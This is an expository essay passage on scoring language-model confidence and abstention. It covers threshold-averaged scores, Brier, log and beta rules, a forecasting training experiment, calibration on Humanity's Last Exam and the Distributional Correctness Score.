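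Testing at several penalties detects more differences in confidence than testing at one, but it still misses some. Kalai and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 percent, which can't distinguish a model that is 55 percent sure from one that is 70 percent sure, because both should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the other two. To reward every difference in confidence, an evaluator needs thresholds everywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

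Averaging over all those thresholds produces a familiar formula. Let $p$ be the model's confidence, and suppose that it answers at every threshold below $p$ and abstains at every threshold above it. Let $x$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With credit for abstention, the model earns $x$ whenever it answers and $t$ whenever it abstains. If every threshold counts equally, its average score is

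$$\int_0^p x\,dt + \int_p^1 t\,dt = px + \frac{1-p^2}{2} = \frac12 + \frac12\bigl[x - (p-x)^2\bigr]$$

The last step works because $x^2 = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1. The expression in square brackets is correctness minus the squared confidence error, the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. Training a model with that reward is in effect training it on open rubrics with every possible threshold at once.

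A model that is 70 percent sure of its answer scores 0.745 on average if it acts on that confidence, 0.725 if it acts as though it were 50 percent sure, and 0.70 if it acts as though it were certain. If it never answers, it averages 0.50.

Instead of asking each question at every threshold, an evaluator can draw a random threshold for each question, which gives the same average in the long run. The evaluator can also ask for the model's confidence once and infer whether it would have answered at each threshold, but this assumes that the model acts on its stated confidence. A model might report 60 percent confidence and still answer when told to do so only if it is at least 90 percent confident.

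The derivation assumes that the answer stays the same at every threshold. But a model might name an exact year when errors carry no penalty and say "in the 1850s" when the penalty is large, or it might reason for longer when the penalty is larger. Its average score would then depend on more than one answer and one confidence.

Other proper scores come from giving some thresholds more weight than others. To derive them, compare the model at each threshold with someone who already knows whether its answer is right. If the answer is right, abstaining loses $1-t$. If it is wrong, answering loses $t$, the credit that abstaining would have earned. With a weight $w(t)$ on each threshold, the total losses are

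$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if right}, \qquad \int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if wrong}$$

A constant weight of 2 gives $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is the Brier score. For log loss, the weight is $1/\bigl(t(1-t)\bigr)$. The factors cancel, leaving

$$\int_p^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\ln p, \qquad \int_0^p \frac{dt}{1-t} = -\ln(1-p)$$

The table compares the weights at three thresholds.

| Score | Weight at 50% | Weight at 90% | Weight at 99% |
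|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log loss | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| A single penalty of 1 | all of it | 0 | 0 |

Mark Schervish proved the general result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of these losses. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. A single penalty puts all the weight on one threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

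An evaluator who chooses a proper score is choosing how much weight each confidence threshold gets, and therefore how much each kind of user counts. For example, a user who would act on an answer only at 90 percent confidence or higher cares about the 90 percent threshold.

This also means that error penalties and abstention credits, which give the same incentives on one question, can rank models differently when scores are averaged across thresholds. Converting a credit of $t$ into an error penalty divides the score by $1-t$, so a 90 percent threshold gets ten times as much weight as a threshold of zero. A simple average of the scores at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 therefore depends mostly on the highest penalty.

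### Objections to rewarding abstention

Real users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering, so tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such tests could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. An evaluator would penalize false answers more heavily when they could do more harm, without telling the model the penalty.

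That is a good reason to keep both kinds of test. An open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, which matters to a company that can put a threshold in its instructions to the model. It is weak evidence of how the model behaves by default. GPT-5-mini went from abstaining on most SimpleQA questions to answering nearly all of them when the instructions changed, so its results under one set of instructions are a poor guide to its results under the other.

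Another objection is that nobody knows the right penalty, because the harm of an error depends on the task and the user. The reversals in the AA-Omniscience table show that the choice of penalty can change how models rank. OpenAI's preprint argues that the problem is worst when the penalty is hidden, because each developer then has to guess how cautious to make its model, and in general no model is best at every penalty. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can adapt to each one and may rank first at all of them, so even arbitrary or random thresholds would be fair.

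This answers the complaint about fairness to developers better than the one about relevance to users. Leaderboard designers who need a single number must still decide how much weight to give each threshold, and Schervish's result shows that switching to a proper score doesn't avoid that decision. Publishing results at several thresholds avoids it, because readers can look at the threshold closest to their needs.

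Frequent abstention might also drive users away. Responding to OpenAI's preprint in The Conversation in September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggested that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30 percent of queries, people used to confident answers would soon abandon it. This prediction was untested, but the commercial pressure is plausible. With the consistency check, GPT-5 abstained on 44 percent of SimpleQA questions.

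The drawback is smaller than that figure suggests, for three reasons. SimpleQA consists of difficult questions about obscure facts, so the same model would abstain much less in everyday use. Better models also need to abstain less. On the harder AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Fable 5.2 abstained or gave a partly correct answer only about 9 percent of the time. Finally, a company could set a lower threshold for casual questions, such as 30 percent, which would remove the wildest guesses and keep most useful answers.

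A model can also give its best guess and say how unsure it is, which lets each user apply their own threshold. Abstaining withholds that information, and some graders ignore it when it is given. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the response counts as not attempted and scores 0, the same as a blank.

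The main argument for withholding a guess is that some users ignore warnings. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but still gives the user a false answer every time. OpenAI's preprint adds that numerical confidence can sound unnatural in conversation, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. "I don't know" is plainly a better answer in that case, but a doctor weighing two diagnoses may find a guess labelled 40 percent far more useful than no answer.

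## Brier, log and other proper scores compared

An evaluator who asks for probabilities must also choose a scoring rule. Under any strictly proper rule, the honest report has the best expected score, so in theory the choice shouldn't change what a forecaster reports. In practice, the choice affects both what models learn and how they rank, because forecasters are imperfect, tests are short and some answer keys are wrong.

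### Five proper rules as training rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper rules, changing only the rule between copies. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. For each question, the model saw summaries of news published before a cutoff date, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. They trained it on eight such responses per question, using a version of GRPO that leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation.

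The table shows the test results. The next section explains the spherical and beta rules. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training rule | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) | Mean output in tokens |
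|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five trained copies had better Brier scores than the untrained model. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5 percent, the share of test questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.204.

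The differences among the trained copies are much smaller. The Brier-trained copy's Brier score was only 0.0005 better than the log-trained copy's, and this advantage disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained three more copies with each rule, changing only the random seed. In those runs, the log-trained copies had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), and each had a better log score than every Brier-trained copy. The advantage of log training on the log score is therefore better supported than any advantage of Brier training on the Brier score.

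The other three rules had one training run each, so their results could be largely due to luck. A copy also didn't always do best on the rule used to train it. The Brier-trained copy beat the spherical-trained copy on the spherical score, and the copy trained on the Beta(8,8) rule scored worst of the five on that rule.

The comparison has other limits. The wordiest copy produced about seven times as much text as the briefest, so the copies didn't use equal amounts of computing power. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every rule instead of tuning them for each. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the question set, and the other two are academics at INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which rule performs best.

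### Where each rule is sensitive

Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of tests at different cutoffs, as Schervish showed. The beta rules set those weights directly:

$$w(t) \propto t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}$$

Beta(1,1) weights every cutoff equally and gives the Brier score up to a constant. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, peaking at 12.5 percent, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near 50 percent. The linear score is the probability given to the outcome. Dividing it by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$ makes it proper and gives the spherical score.

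If the real chance of an event is $q$ and a forecaster reports a lower number $p$, the expected cost is

$$\int_p^q (q-t)\,w(t)\,dt$$

The table compares two errors of ten percentage points. One forecaster says 1 percent when the real chance is 11 percent, and another says 40 percent when it is 50 percent.

| Rule | Is there a worst possible score? | Cost of the 1 percent error, as a multiple of the 40 percent error |
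|---|---|---|
| Log | No | 8.3 |
| Beta(2,8) | Yes | 3.5 |
| Brier | Yes | 1 |
| Spherical | Yes | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | Yes | Less than 0.0001 |

The log score gives by far the larger penalty to the error near zero, while Beta(8,8) gives that error almost none. Beta(2,8) penalizes overconfidence near 0 percent but barely penalizes it near 100 percent, so it suits questions about rare events better than questions about near-certain ones.

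These differences matter in training because the model learns by comparing its eight forecasts with one another. If an event doesn't happen and the forecasts range from 1 to 11 percent, Beta(8,8) gives them almost identical scores, so the model learns almost nothing from that question. Since 73 percent of the training questions resolved "no", good forecasts would often have been low. That may be why the Beta(8,8) copy remained almost as badly calibrated as the untrained model, though Turtel and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

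Because the log score has no worst value, one forecast of zero for an event that happens can also make the average infinite. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by limiting all forecasts to the range from 0.1 to 99.9 percent. A forecast of 0.1 percent for an event that happens still adds 6.9 points of log loss, as much as ten forecasts of 50 percent. The worst possible Brier score, 1, equals the total from four forecasts of 50 percent. Because of the limits, their experiment didn't test the log score's largest penalties.

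### How much each rule pays for finding out more

Proper scoring rules reward knowledge as well as honesty, and some reward knowledge more than others do. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who must state the chance that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's true chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Today the forecaster can flip it any number of times, paying $c$ per flip.

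If the forecaster has flipped the coin $n$ times and estimates the chance of heads at $x$, one more flip raises the expected score by about

$$\frac{x(1-x)\,G''(x)}{2n^2}$$

Here $G$ is the honest forecaster's expected score, the convex curve that defines the rule, and $G''$ measures how sharply it bends at $x$. The forecaster stops flipping when this gain falls below $c$, so a rule whose curve bends more sharply at $x$ leads to more flips there.

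Any rule buys more flips if the evaluator doubles all the payments, so Neyman and colleagues put the rules on a common scale. A perfectly informed forecaster earns the same average amount under each, and one who never flips the coin earns nothing. When flips are cheap, the average error is then proportional to

$$c^{1/4}\int_0^1 \left(\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}\right)^{1/4} dx$$

The integral is 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score, compared with 0.253 for the best possible rule. A forecaster paid by the Brier score therefore has an average error about 7 percent larger than one paid by the log score. Because error falls only with the fourth root of the payment, the evaluator would have to pay about a third more to close that gap. If the evaluator cares mainly about avoiding very large errors, the Brier score does slightly better than the log score.

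The theory doesn't predict much about the training experiment, in which every copy of GPT-OSS-120B got the same news summaries and faced no penalty for longer reasoning. The Brier-trained copy wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one. A fairer test would penalize an agent for each search and count its searches under each scoring rule.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals and one question per cardinal, asking whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1 percent chance. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5 percent to each of the others. The table gives their scores.

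| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10 percent for five, 0.5 percent for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

Exactly one cardinal in 100 becomes pope, so the uninformative forecast is perfectly calibrated. The informed forecast looks worse because one front-runner in five succeeded, not one in ten. Both proper scores prefer the informed forecast. (Lower is better in all three columns.)

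The Brier score does so because it measures calibration and discrimination together. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. To split the score, put all forecasts with the same stated probability $p_k$ into one group. Let $f_k$ be that group's share of all forecasts and $o_k$ the frequency with which its events happened. The average Brier score within the group is

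$$(p_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

Averaging the second term over all groups gives $o(1-o) - \sum_k f_k(o_k-o)^2$, where $o$ is the overall frequency. The full score is therefore

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k f_k(p_k-o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k f_k(o_k-o)^2 \;+\; o(1-o)$$

The first term penalizes poor calibration, the second is subtracted and rewards discrimination, and the third depends only on the events. Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. For the informed conclave forecast it gives 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099, so discrimination lowers the score almost four times as much as poor calibration raises it.

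Turtel and colleagues use a different split, based on a statistical model of how forecasts arise. They attribute improvements to less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and more information. The table shows each source's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

| Training rule | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
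|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the log-trained copy gained more from steadier forecasts and the Brier-trained copy gained more from better-informed ones. Turtel and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared the reruns, so it is more reliable than the gap in Brier scores. The contrast matters to a user who can ask a model the same question several times, because combining the forecasts cancels some of the noise. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained copy's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained copy's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

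### Rare events and wrong answer keys

A reader can learn little from a Brier score without knowing how hard the questions were. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate $b$ has an expected score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for events with a 50 percent chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5 percent chance. The second score looks much better but takes no more skill.

Mixing rare-event and coin-flip questions also affects rankings. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 of each. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate on the coin-flip questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.099. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher.

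The log score gives rare events more weight but doesn't reverse this result. If the second forecaster's 0.15 comes from calibrated forecasts of about 18 and 82 percent, the average log loss is 0.347 for the perfect predictor of rare events and 0.338 for the second forecaster. An earthquake insurer would still prefer the forecaster with the higher loss. The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores for common and rare events, alongside the scores from always forecasting the base rate.

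Mistakes in the answer key cause a different problem. If an evaluator records the wrong outcome with probability $\eta$, an event with a real chance $p$ gets recorded as a "yes" with probability

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)p$$

When some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a strictly proper score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that an event will be recorded as having happened, instead of its true probability $p$. With a 5 percent error rate, the best report for an event with a 0.1 percent chance is about 5.1 percent. These errors distort both scores, but the log score far more. Reporting 0.1 percent raises the expected log loss from 0.20 to 0.35, but the expected Brier score only from 0.048 to 0.051.

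When some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster can get a better expected log score by capping extreme probabilities than by reporting them honestly. Paleka and colleagues consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If 5 percent of outcomes are wrong, the best limits are about 9 and 91 percent, and moving any forecast outside them to the nearer limit lowers the expected log loss from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain is small because few of these questions are close to certain. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for one automated method of resolving questions.

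### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few widely quoted tests of knowledge that ask for confidence. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe the method. A model answers each question and states its confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The evaluators group the answers by confidence and calculate

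$$\sqrt{\sum_k f_k(c_k-a_k)^2}$$

where $c_k$ is a group's average confidence, $a_k$ its accuracy and $f_k$ its share of the answers. This is the square root of the calibration part of the Brier score. It isn't directly comparable with the calibration errors in the training experiments, which average the gaps without squaring them.

Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists both accuracy and calibration error. The table below combines its top two entries as of December 2026 with earlier results. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as of May. The last column gives the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain.

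| Model or entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second on the leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97.3 |

Calibration error has fallen a lot since GPT-4o, partly because models now answer more questions correctly. If a model always reports 100% confidence, its calibration error falls by one point for each point of accuracy it gains. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is less than three points lower than it would be if the model always reported 100% confidence. The second entry on the leaderboard has nearly the same accuracy but an error of 20, so its confidence is a much better guide to how often it is right overall.

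Scale Labs ranks the entries by accuracy, though it calls calibration error an important metric. A combined score might reverse the top two. If both discriminate equally well between their right and wrong answers, the decomposition of the Brier score implies that the second-ranked entry scores about 0.11 lower, which is better. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy, as Damani and colleagues did in training, would then put that entry ahead by about 0.03. The published numbers don't include discrimination, so the order under the combined score is unknown.

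The test also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed to answer correctly. A model that is right on 80 percent of the ordinary questions it answers with 80 percent confidence could do much worse on questions chosen this way. Errors in the answer key add to the effect, because a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer it gave with high confidence. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partially replicated the finding.

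Calibration error isn't a proper score, because it doesn't reward a model for distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. On a finite test, it can even favor a model that reports the same probability for both. Suppose the earlier model, with a 50 percent chance of being right on half the questions and a 90 percent chance on the other half, answers 100 questions. If it reports these probabilities, chance alone will typically produce a calibration error of about 6 percentage points by the formula above. If it reports 70 percent every time, the typical error is about 4 points, because all 100 answers fall into one group. Reporting the true probabilities still gives a better Brier score on average.

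### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that include "I don't know" as an extra option. The score depends on the probability a model gives the correct answer and on how it divides the rest between wrong answers and "I don't know". Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40 percent. One gives nearly all of the remaining 60 percent to wrong answers, and the other gives 39 percent to "I don't know" and 21 percent to wrong answers. Both get the same log score, because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but Burns argues that the second model is safer.

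With $p_c$ for the probability on the correct answer, $P_W$ for the total on wrong answers and $s$ for the probability on "I don't know", the score is

$$(l_c\,p_c - l_w P_W)(1-s)$$

The evaluator chooses the weights $l_c$ and $l_w$, which are both 1 by default. The two models then score −0.19 and 0.12.

Maximizing the expected score shows whether the rule is proper. Suppose the model's likeliest answer has a chance $q$ of being right. For any fixed $s$, the model does best to put all the remaining probability on that answer, which gives an expected score of

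$$\bigl[l_c q - l_w(1-q)\bigr](1-s)^2$$

The best choice is $s = 0$ if the bracket is positive and $s = 1$ if it is negative. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by putting all its probability on its best answer when $q$ is above $l_w/(l_c+l_w)$, and all of it on "I don't know" when $q$ is below. At the default weights, a model that gives one answer 70 percent and another 30 percent has an expected score of 0.16 if it reports those probabilities and 0.40 if it reports 100 percent for the first answer.

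The score is therefore improper, as Burns acknowledges. It penalizes honest probabilities and gives the same incentives as a simple error penalty of $l_w/l_c$. It also doesn't reward partial hedging towards "I don't know", since either full certainty or full abstention always does at least as well.

Burns calls the score "intentionally not a proper scoring rule" and argues that calibrated probabilities make little sense for factual questions because their answers are fixed. But a model's stated confidence reflects incomplete information even when the answer is fixed, and users benefit from seeing it.

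The impropriety also affects how to read the results, because an honestly uncertain model can score below zero. A model that finds four options equally likely, and gives each 25 percent, scores −0.5. It has failed to use the "I don't know" option, but it isn't confidently wrong. Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model had a negative average, which Burns takes as a sign of overconfidence. The highest average was 0.19, from Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8 percent. Some of the gap between those two figures could come from honest uncertainty.

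### Choosing a score

The table sets out when each score is useful and what an evaluator needs in order to calculate it.

| Score | Good for | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | General comparisons, especially if some recorded outcomes may be wrong | A probability and an outcome for every question |
| Log | Questions where the difference between 1 and 0.01 percent matters and the outcomes are reliable | The same, with any floor on probabilities fixed in advance |
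| Beta rules | Users who act within a known range of probabilities | The same, with weights chosen from how those users decide |
| Calibration error | Finding out whether a model is too sure or not sure enough | The same, with many questions at each level of confidence |
| Distributional Correctness Score | Describing how a model divides its probability on multiple-choice questions | A probability for every option, including "I don't know" |

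These comparisons give no strong reason to choose the spherical score. On average, it rewards extra knowledge the least, and the copy trained with it did not lead on any of the four forecasting measures in the main experiment.

The Brier score is the safest default for most tests. If evaluators publish each probability and outcome instead of only the averages, readers can calculate the log score, apply their own weights or separate rare events from common ones. Humanity's Last Exam records each model's confidence in each answer, so Scale could add Brier scores for existing entries without running the models again.
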